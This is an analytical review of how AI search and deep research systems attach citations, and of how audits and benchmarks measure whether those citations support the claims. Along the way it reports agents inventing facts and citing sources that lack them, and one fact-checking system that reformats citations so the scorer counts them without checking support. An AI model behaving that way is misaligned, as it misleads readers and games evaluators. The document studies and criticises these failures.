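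### Whether length leaves room for better support

A longer text can be easier to support than a short one if the writer uses the extra room for qualifications and citations. Suppose adding limits and explanations increases a report from 100 claims to 140 but raises p, the probability that each claim is supported, from 0.95 to 0.99. The expected number of unsupported claims falls from 5 to 1.4. If errors are independent, the chance that every claim is supported rises from 0.6% to 24%.

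An experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues suggests that models can use the extra room this way. They had two models rewrite their own reports, in some conditions with the full text of the documents the model had originally cited, and in others with instructions to match the strength of its claims to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions rated 3 or higher for smoothing.

| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
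|---|---|---|
| Original report from web search | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

With both, the reports were 30% to 40% longer but contained slightly fewer main conclusions. Some of the extra length seems to have gone into stating limits. But length alone didn't cause the improvement, since Luna's reports were even longer with only the documents and improved much less. Access to the full text probably mattered because the original agents had read so little of it, and a model can't report a limitation that appears only in a part of the paper it never read. Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 2%.

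Without such help, longer reports don't seem to be more careful. Among reports by the same system, longer ones had slightly more smoothing (correlation 0.12). Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports and had the most smoothing. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) also cites an audit in which deep research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to debate questions, which call for many qualifications.

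More citations would help with chains of evidence, where models tend to cite too few documents. But the models that Buchmann and Gurevych tested also tended to cite more wrong documents as they came closer to the right number, and *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that more searching made citations less accurate. The number of cited documents also did not predict smoothing among reports by the same system.

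Qualifications can also make a claim easier to support by weakening it. "Repairs may cost more than expected" is much easier to support than "Repairs cost twice as much as the bridge", but it gives the reader very little information. A useful qualification gives the conditions under which the claim holds, and those conditions also need support.

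## How unsupported claims enter while a report is being written

A system can attach citations as it writes, choose its evidence before writing, or write first and look for sources afterwards. Each approach rules out some errors and allows others.

### Citing while writing

In generation-time citation, the model reads the retrieved documents and then writes the text and its citation markers together. This takes one pass and often needs no special training, though *C²-Cite* (2026) points out that it relies on the model following the prompt's format. Software can check that every marker refers to a document the system retrieved, which rules out invented sources. This check can't ensure that the document supports the sentence, because the model generates a marker the same way it generates any other word.

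The second Halden sentence contains the kind of error to expect. A model with both sources in its input could take the traffic figure from Source 1, add the closure from Source 2 and cite only Source 1 at the end of the sentence. The sentence would look complete, and the model would go on to the next one.

Finding the right document is also easier than finding the right passage in it. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two open models follow each claim with a document's label and the exact words that support the claim. On ASQA, Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 33.9% for documents but only 12.8% for passages. The order of the documents seemed to matter too. On biomedical questions with five documents each, 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two.

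Blocking any word that would depart from the document's text raised the passage score on ASQA to 55.1%. Letting the model write freely and then replacing each inexact quotation with the closest match in the cited document raised it to 61.9%. On the biomedical questions, this replacement raised Qwen's score from 6.2% to 24.2% but lowered the other model's from 28.8% to 20.9%.

### Choosing the evidence first

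In evidence-first writing, the system selects passages and then builds sentences from them. *Attribute First, then Generate* described an early version in 2024. A model copies relevant passages from the documents, sorts them into groups that each fit in one sentence, and then writes a sentence from each group. The passages in the group become the sentence's citation. For the Halden cost comparison, the passages giving the two prices would form one group, so the sentence would cite both sources.

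The table compares this method with a model that cited whole documents while writing. In the evidence-first version that people rated, the model planned and wrote the sentences in a single step.

| Task | Method | Sentences with full support | Time to check a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Long answers | Citing while writing | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
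| News summaries | Evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| News summaries | Citing while writing | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

Evidence-first summaries were judged by a stricter test, so their lower score doesn't mean that they were less accurate. Each of their sentences needed support from a short passage, while support for the other method's sentences could come from anywhere in a whole document. About 42% of the 109 sentences that raters judged unsupported had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected passage or the one next to it. The model still had access to the text around the selected passages and sometimes used it.

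*VeriTrace* (2026), a deep research system, prevents this by hiding the surrounding text. The model that writes a section receives only the planned points and the exact quotations for them, and a filter then deletes any citation marker for a source outside that set. But the model can still add a detail from memory and cite one of the permitted sources for it.

*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) goes further and answers questions only with passages copied from documents. This prevents paraphrasing errors, but it also rules out the many sentences a long report needs that no single source states, such as the Halden cost comparison.

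Accurate writing can't make up for a poor selection of passages. If the selected passages leave out a study that found the opposite, a sentence may be fully supported by its citations and still mislead the reader.

### Finding sources afterwards

In post-hoc citation, a system starts with a draft and looks for documents that fit each claim. This can add citations to claims that the writer left uncited. Some systems that Schreieder and colleagues describe also revise the draft to fit the evidence they find, so they can correct or remove unsupported claims.

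However, a search for matching text favours pages that agree with the draft. For the last Halden sentence, a search might turn up a tourist website that calls the bridge the region's most important crossing. The claim would then have support, even though the model never used the website when writing it and a traffic survey might contradict it. The closest match may also fail to support the claim. For example, "The bridge reopened in 1962" is very similar to "The bridge closed in 1962". Yeginbergen and colleagues likewise note that the most similar passage isn't necessarily the best evidence.

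Some citation repairs raise an article's score without making its claims better supported. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles, then fixes malformed citation markers and replaces filenames with web addresses so that the scoring software will count the citations. The system's developers say that this step doesn't check whether the evidence supports the sentence.

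Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model for nearly every method. "Correctness" combines precision and recall, measured against each dataset's reference citations, and "coverage" is the share of reference citations that appear in the response. The table shows the most elaborate method of each type.

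| Dataset | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 77% |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off: citing afterwards gives higher coverage, and citing while writing gives higher precision. They recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing for strict checks of single claims. But of the four datasets, only FEVER clearly shows a trade-off. On ALCE, citing afterwards did better on both measures, and on the other two, correctness was about the same.

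These measures also have problems. A page that isn't among the reference citations may support a claim just as well as one that is. The definitions of recall and coverage are almost identical, yet on FEVER the method that cited while writing had 88% recall and 27% coverage, so it isn't clear what coverage measures.

Human ratings are closer to a test of support. Two library specialists passed an answer only if its sources backed every claim. Averaged over all methods and datasets, 78% of answers passed when citations were added after the text was written, compared with 69% when citations were written alongside the text.

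Saxena and colleagues also argue that retrieval matters more than whether citations are added during or after generation. On FEVER, adding retrieval raised the correctness of citations added during generation from 27% to 77%. On ALCE, however, adding citations afterward scored 88% without retrieval and 34% with it, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

### From search result to final report

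In a deep research system, a fact may pass through several models before it reaches the reader. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces facts through AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026.

In AI-Q, a search service returns extracts copied from web pages, along with a summary that covers several pages. A researcher agent turns this material into notes with citations. An orchestrator agent, which directs the others, then writes the final report from the notes and the extracts attached to them.

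An invented detail can pass from a search summary into the final report. In one case, the search summary said that a new US Space Force office would put its data on objects between the Earth and the Moon into joint databases. None of the pages behind the summary mentioned this. The researcher agent repeated the claim in its notes and attached links to two real articles. The orchestrator then reported plans to put the data into shared databases, with three links. Both agents were faithful to what they had received, but the linked articles don't contain the claim.

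Rewording can make such errors harder to notice. Another researcher agent invented a set of commands for scheduling Google's cloud software and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator replaced the commands with a vaguer sentence about schedules but kept the citation.

To find where an error began, the team behind the study tests each agent against its own inputs. For each sentence that needs a citation, a model judge collects the passages in the agent's inputs that support it. The judge then looks for four types of error:

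- **Hallucination:** the inputs don't fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the inputs support the sentence, but only with the help of passages that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** passages with citations support the sentence, but the agent gave it none.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has citations, but they leave out a source that it needs.

In one uncited output, AI-Q's orchestrator paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but left out the link that was in the notes. If a single agent had written the Halden passage from its two sources, the claim about the closure would count as having insufficient citations, and the last sentence would count as a hallucination if the judge thought it needed a citation.

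The team ran the systems on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The table shows the share of sampled items with an error.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts copied from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Search summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Planner's outline | 22.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Researcher agent's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
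| Reporter agent's draft | No such agent | 61.6% | No such agent |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made the fewest errors when they worked from one page at a time. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise each page separately, while AI-Q's search service combines several pages, and its summaries had far more errors. The agents also use different models, which may explain part of the gap. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator but a small open model as its researcher agent, and TrajectoryKit uses one small open model throughout.

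These rates include much text that never reaches the final report, so the team also started with unsupported sentences in the finished reports and worked backwards. If a sentence fails the test against the orchestrator's inputs, the method assigns the error to the orchestrator. If it passes, the method tests the notes that the sentence relied on, and continues until it finds an error or reaches the original page.

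Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors arose at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher agent. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

The other two systems failed differently. MS-Agent's errors were split almost evenly between the orchestrator and the reporter agent, which drafts the chapters. Its final reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which a reader can't open. All of TrajectoryKit's errors arose at the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

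AI-Q's orchestrator accounts for most of the final errors, even though the researcher agent makes mistakes more than twice as often. This is probably partly because many bad notes never make it into the report. But the method also stops at the first error it finds when tracing back from the report. If the researcher agent invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method counts the error only against the orchestrator. The 84.7% may therefore understate how many errors began in the notes.

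The automatic judge is another source of uncertainty. Two people labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge matched the final human label 76% of the time (Cohen's kappa was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the two people). With so small a sample, the true agreement could plausibly be about 63% to 86%, and no sentences came from the other two systems. The method also chose the same supporting passages as people only 75% of the time. Because it uses these passages to decide which agent to test next, mistakes can build up as it works backwards. The large differences between MS-Agent's page summaries and its later drafts are probably real, but the exact shares of each error type are less certain.

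The team then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher agent's notes with extracts from the pages those notes cited. The other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
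| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points with little effect on report quality, but each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gain could partly be due to chance. The instruction seems to have worked as intended, since uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. About 30% of the statements that needed support still lacked it.

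### Requiring a quotation for every claim

Requiring the writing model to quote its evidence also makes support easier to check. Zhang and colleagues did this in their clinical study, where every model received the same guideline sections for a question. Software checked that each quotation appeared in its section, and a model judge then decided whether the quotations alone supported the claim.

The table shows the share of each model's claims that passed each check. The last column adds claims for which a model found the missing evidence elsewhere in the same sections.

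| Model | Has a citation | Has an accurate quotation | At least partial support | Full support | Full support, with evidence found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
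| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The two weakest models in the table often failed to cite or quote accurately. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the source. The stronger models quoted almost perfectly, but their quotations often left part of the claim unsupported.

The software checks whether the quotation matches the source, but not whether it supports the claim. It would accept Source 1's sentence about 4,000 vehicles a day as the quotation for the claim about the Halden closure, because the sentence appears in Source 1.

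In most of the failures that Zhang and colleagues found, the claim added a detail that was not in the quotation. Of the 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 that were not fully supported by their quotations, 347 failed this way. One example is the aspirin claim, whose quotation did not mention the twelfth week. In another, GLM-5.2 wrote that high-intensity statins are preferred for high-risk patients because they can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%, and gave doses for two drugs. The quotation named both drugs as preferred but included neither the doses nor the 50% figure.

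Less often, a claim overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by changing "should" to "must". Other claims extended a recommendation to more patients than the guideline did, or presented an association as a cause. These changes in wording can be small, but they matter a lot to a doctor deciding whether to treat someone.

Longer claims were less likely to be fully supported. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59.3% of its claims with fewer than 25 words, but only 28.1% of those with 35 or more. Length doesn't explain the whole difference between models, though, because the corresponding figures for GPT-5.4 were 81.0% and 72.1%.

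The instructions were also partly responsible, because they asked for a short quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quotation that supported every point in the claim, the rate of full support rose by 11.3 percentage points on average, and the quotations became about a quarter longer. Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0%, which still left nearly half of its claims without a sufficient quotation.

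The last column of the table suggests that most of the missing details came from the guidelines and that the models quoted too little. The column may somewhat overstate this, because the model that found the extra evidence also judged that it completed the support, and the software checked only that the quoted words appeared in the guidelines.

### Assigning documents to claims before writing

A model that must quote its sources still chooses its evidence as it writes. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) use a separate model to choose the evidence first in *CAGE*. They argue that this choice is hard because there are so many possible combinations. With n documents, each claim can cite any of 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so there are (2ⁿ − 1)ᵐ ways to assign citations to m claims. For three claims and five documents, that is 31³, or 29,791.

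In CAGE, a model with 9 billion parameters reads the question and five documents and produces a map that links each point the answer can make to the documents that together support it. The system discards documents that support no point and declines to answer if no point has support. A second model then writes one sentence for each point and cites the linked documents.

For the Halden passage, a correct map would link the closure to Source 2 and the cost comparison to both sources. It would have no entry for the bridge's importance, so nothing in the map would prompt the second model to write that sentence.

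To train the first model, Yan and colleagues had one language model draft maps and another remove any point that its documents didn't support. They then tested the map model with two commercial models as writers. The table shows the results on ASQA. "Unsupported facts" are those that the five documents together don't support.

| Writer | Citation F1 | Unsupported facts | Answers with an unsupported fact | Answer correctness score |
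|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 70.7% | 38.0% | 62.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with map | 92.3% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 73.2% | 40.9% | 83.5% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with map | 94.5% | 5.8% | 18.9% | 65.3% |

With the map, both models wrote far fewer unsupported facts, but their correctness scores fell by about 5 points. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, GPT-5.5's citation F1 rose from 49.8% to 89.2%, while its correctness fell from 46.7% to 32.9%. Without the map, the models may have filled gaps from memory, often correctly. The loss in correctness is large, but it may be worth accepting for a reader who wants to check every claim.

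The links in the map seem to matter more than the removal of irrelevant documents. In a test with a smaller writer model, Yan and colleagues kept the selected documents but removed the map's structure. The overall score, which averages correctness, citation F1 and the decision whether to answer, fell from 69.9% to 52.6%.

CAGE has been tested only on answers to single questions. In a long report, the map would have to cover hundreds of claims, including conclusions that draw on several sections. Errors in the map would also carry over into the text. The map model lost supporting evidence in 15.4% of cases, and the writer cannot recover it. But a checker can at least compare each point in the map with its documents before the system writes the text.

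## What audits of working systems have found, and why their figures differ

Audits of working systems have put the share of supported claims or citations at under 40% to over 90%. Some of this range reflects real differences between systems, but much of it comes from how the auditors divided the text, which sources they accepted and what they used as the denominator.

### Search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to four search engines that answer in prose. The queries included old Google searches, new Reddit questions, and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Crowdworkers judged the answers sentence by sentence, pairing each sentence only with the citation markers inside it.

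On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The table shows both figures for each engine, along with the raters' average score for how useful the answers seemed.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
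| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat often gave no citations at all, which pulls the average recall down a lot. The other three engines average 65.0%.

Raters tended to find engines with more accurate citations less useful (correlation −0.96), but this figure apparently rests on only four data points, because the four pairs of averages in the table give the same value. Liu and colleagues attribute the correlation to the copying described earlier, since engines whose sentences stayed closer to the cited page had higher precision (correlation 0.80). Raters gave an average usefulness score of 4.50 out of 5 to answers in which about half the sentences lacked full support, so a reader's impression of an answer is evidently a poor guide to how well its citations support it.

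Recall also varied with the type of question, averaging 63.4% for Google queries with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions, which web pages rarely answer directly. Rao and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered expert questions, 4.0% of its links failed to load in mathematics, compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Two audits of the same system can therefore produce different figures just because they used different questions.

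### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

The largest of these audits covers AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims. It then compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

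| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms or by inference | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the first two labels as support. The other three labels total 11.0%, of which 7.0% is missing evidence and 4.1% is contradiction or conflict.

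Both stages were tested against human judgment. Two annotators checked 1,379 claims from 100 overviews and found only 24 that were badly extracted, but they also found 273 facts that the extractor had missed, about a sixth of the total. Nobody knows how many of the missed facts had support. If they were unsupported twice as often as the extracted claims, the overall rate of unsupported claims would be 12.8%.

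For the second stage, the annotators relabelled 20 claims for each label and agreed with the model on 98 of the 100, including all 60 it had labelled "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted". The model therefore doesn't seem to raise false alarms when it compares a claim with the text it has. The test is less informative about the "clear" claims, which make up most of the total. The annotators found the label too generous for one of the 20 they checked. "Vague" may simply have been the better label, but if 5% of all "clear" claims lacked support, the unsupported share would rise by about 4 points.

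Other problems could make 11.0% too high. The researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which supply about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every omitted or contradicted claim in the overviews that cite them, the unsupported rate would fall to 5.3%. This assumption is very generous, because it counts a claim as supported even when another cited page contradicts it. If those pages supported only the omitted claims, the rate would be about 6.7%.

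Live data caused a smaller problem. Google answers weather queries with current figures from its own feeds, and the forecast page had often changed by the time the researchers' software opened it. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category passed, but just 128 overviews were in that category.

The pairing rule favours Google because a claim passes if any cited page supports it, as under the all-sources rule described earlier, and Google's overviews cite a median of eight pages.

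Xu and colleagues also report that 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. This is well above the figure of about 22% calculated earlier by assuming that errors are independent. Some of the difference arises because overviews vary in length, and short ones are more likely to have no errors. The rest probably arises because unsupported claims cluster in certain overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support, and in 64 none did.

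### Fourteen models writing reports

Citations in longer reports did much worse in *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026). Researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. Software split the reports into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations, also applying a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. Each pair was then checked for whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows the pass rates for seven of the models.

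| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the share of citations that passed the factual test ranged from 39% to 77% and averaged 55%. A reader might not notice the failures, because someone who clicks on a citation and skims the page will usually find a working link and the right subject (the first two columns), and may well stop there.

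The three open models scored between 24% and 51% on the factual test, but they often failed to produce a cited report. Pixtral Large produced one for only 16.7% of queries. The sample may not have been the stated 130 queries, because no whole number out of 130 gives 16.7%, or the 83.3% listed for Claude Haiku 4.5. All the success rates fit a sample of 30 or a multiple of 30. If it was 30, Pixtral Large's score on the factual test would come from five reports.

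OpenAI's models cited the most and tended to score lower than Anthropic's. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between thoroughness and accuracy, but the scoring method could produce the same pattern. The judge checks one citation at a time, so a model that combines several sources in a sentence will lose more points than one that cites a single page.

### Whether more searching makes citations worse

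The same problem affects the study's most striking result. The researchers limited how many tool calls (actions such as a web search) two models could make per report, and raised the limit from 2 to 150. The table shows the share of citations that passed the factual test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
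| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The abstract describes this as an average drop of about 42%, but the figure is in percentage points. It is the average of a 61.9-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22.1-point drop for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its initial score and Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

The researchers blame information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to draw on is more likely to mix up their facts. This is plausible, but they didn't test it against other explanations.

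An alternative explanation is that reports based on more searching contain more sentences that combine sources, and the method marks the citations on those sentences as failures. As a rough calculation, suppose every citation on a combined sentence failed, while citations on single-source sentences kept passing at the rate seen with two calls. To explain the entire drop for Opus 4.6 at 150 calls, about 28% of its citations would have to be on combined sentences, which is quite believable for a research report. For GPT-5.4 the figure is 79%, which seems too high, so there was probably another cause as well.

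The judge may also have seen only part of each page. For the relevance test, the researchers cut pages to their first 5,000 characters, perhaps two printed pages. They don't mention a limit for the factual test. Their pseudocode passes the same page content to both tests, but this doesn't settle whether the cut applied to both. If it did, any fact that appeared only further down a page would count as unsupported. The factual score would then fall with more searching if the extra calls led models to longer documents or to details deeper inside them. Relevance scores would stay high, as they did, because the opening of a page usually shows its topic.

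Small samples are another concern, especially for Opus 4.6. The paper doesn't report the number of citations at each level, but the figures for Opus 4.6 at 50 and 100 calls fit 30 out of 49 citations and 27 out of 46. Its 80.0% at two calls fits eight out of ten, or even four out of five. These are minimum sizes, since larger multiples would give the same percentages. With about 50 citations, the margin of error is roughly 14 points either way, and it is wider still because citations from the same report aren't independent. Opus 4.6 also scored 54.2% in the main comparison, lower than at any level in this experiment, so something other than the cap evidently moves its score by several points.

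GPT-5.4's drop is harder to explain by chance. Its 78.6% at two calls fits 11 out of 14, in which case the true rate could be as low as about 52%. But its scores at 150 calls fit a sample of 120 or more, so the true rate there is unlikely to be above 25%.

Finally, the judge's accuracy is unclear. People reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts to calibrate it, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge. Without that figure, readers can't correct the scores for the judge's errors or tell whether it made more of them on the complicated sentences that deeper research tends to produce.

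GPT-5.4's citations probably did get worse by this measure as it searched more, but the evidence that Opus 4.6's did is weak. Neither result shows that the models misread their sources more often. Rescoring the same reports, with the judge considering each sentence's citations together and able to read whole pages, would be a fairly easy way to find out.

### DeepResearch Bench

Some earlier systems scored much higher on a benchmark that supplied part of the queries for that study. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected reports in April and May 2025 on 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted statements and their cited links from each report, removed duplicates, and judged whether each linked page gave enough evidence for its statement. The table shows the results for six of the 16 systems. Its last column gives the average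 number of supported statement–link pairs per report.

| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8.4 |

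Citation accuracy is a form of precision, so claims without a citation don't affect it. The count in the last column is meant to reward systems that find more evidence, but it also rises with report length, so the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) recommends giving the length alongside it. The count also excludes unsupported citations. Gemini's figures imply roughly 137 citations in a typical report, about 25 of them unsupported, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's imply fewer than one unsupported citation. A reader who wants a report without errors would therefore choose differently from one who wants a lot of usable evidence.

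Accuracy is an average over tasks, and a task with no citations scores zero. A system whose citations were all correct would score only 50% if half of its reports had no citations. A low score such as Sonar Reasoning Pro's can therefore result from bad citations, missing ones or both.

Unlike *Cited but Not Verified*, Du and colleagues report how well the judge did. On 100 pairs, it accepted 96% of those that people had accepted and rejected 92% of those that people had rejected. If those rates hold for every system, correcting for the judge's errors changes the figures little; OpenAI's 78.0%, for example, becomes 79.5%.

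Dead links may matter more. The links Rao and colleagues tested for their main comparison came from these same reports, and 18.5% of those from Gemini's deep research agent failed to load. Some may have stopped working since 2025. But if Du's judge treated unreadable pages as giving no support, dead links could account for many of the agent's failures, and the accuracy score would be a weaker measure of how well the agent read its sources.

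A measure that also penalises missing citations can produce very different results. *DREAM* (2026) gave two open-source research agents near-zero scores for citation integrity, 4.78 and 1.03, mainly because they rarely attached their claims to specific sources. Smolagents Open Deep Research, which scored 4.78, still had the highest factuality score of the three agents compared. Its few citations might have scored acceptably on a measure that ignores uncited claims.

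### DRACO and newer models

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, grades reports on 100 research tasks using criteria written by experts. Each task has 39.3 criteria on average, and a model judge decides whether a report meets each one. About five criteria per task concern citations, mostly whether the report cites the right primary documents. The "citation quality" score is the weighted share of these criteria met, less penalties for specified faults. It is not a support rate, because a report could cite every expected document and still contain dozens of unsupported claims about other things.

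Citation quality ranged from 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search to 64.6% for Perplexity's own system running on Opus 4.6. Perplexity also chose the tasks, which could have favored its system, but two of its choices should have made the test harder for that system. It drew the tasks from difficult requests, often ones where its users had been dissatisfied, and it sent a task back for revision if its system scored above 90%.

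The choice of judge had a larger effect than most differences between systems. Perplexity's best overall score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top two places were stable across judges but the order below them was not, although the paper describes the ranking as stable. OpenAI's o3 system beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and lost by 9.3 points with Sonnet 4.5.

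Later scores for newer models have the same problem. Steel.dev's June 2026 leaderboard, *DRACO* (2026), ranks Claude Mythos 5 first at 86.4%, based on a test that Anthropic ran with one of its own models as the judge. It lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4% with that judge and at 58.8% in another company's test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge. The leaderboard gives only overall scores, so it doesn't show whether newer models cite better. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a new benchmark, wouldn't help much with this because it mainly measures how much of a structured body of knowledge a report covers.

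### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods and applies each one to the Halden passage, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes.

| | Liu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | *Cited but Not Verified* | Du and colleagues | *DRACO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Search answers | Summaries of about 13 claims | Research reports | Research reports | Research reports |
| Unit | Sentence | Single claim | Sentence with one citation | Statement with one link | Criterion in a rubric |
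| Pairing rule | Markers in the sentence, judged together | All pages cited in the summary | Also covers earlier uncited sentences; each citation judged alone | A model pairs them; each link judged alone | None |
| Source text | Web page | Main text, without social media | Page text, possibly cut | Page text | Rubric in place of sources |
| Passes if | Support is full | Support is clear or vague | The page supports the facts; doubtful cases fail | Evidence is sufficient | The report meets the criterion |
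| Denominator | All statements about the world | All extracted claims | All pairs | Pairs in each report, then averaged over tasks | Total positive weight |
| Main result | 51.5% | 89.0% | 39–77% (commercial models) | 78–90% (deep research agents) | 42–65% (citation quality) |
| Halden passage | 25% | 80% | 25% | 40% | Depends on the rubric |

The first two results match the passage's earlier scores of 25% for whole sentences paired with their own markers and 80% for single claims checked against all the sources.

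*Cited but Not Verified* also gives a score of 25%, but a different sentence passes. It applies the first citation marker to the opening sentence, which passes. The second sentence fails because Source 1 doesn't mention the closure. The cost comparison, the only sentence that passes under Liu's rules, fails twice because neither source supports it alone, even though its citations are correct. The last sentence has no citation, so it isn't counted.

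If the extractor splits the second sentence and links the opening year to Source 1, Du and colleagues' method checks five pairs. Only the pairs for the opening year and for the traffic pass, so the method gives 40%.

### Which comparisons are valid

AI search may have become much more reliable between 2023 and 2026, but the rise from 51.5% to 89.0% can't show it, because the audits used different rules and the same change of rules raises the Halden passage from 25% to 80%. Audits of a single product can differ as much. In the health category, Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in Google's overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?*, the audit of Google's summaries for medical searches, put the rate at 47.1% for statements with citations. Different queries are unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 48 points.

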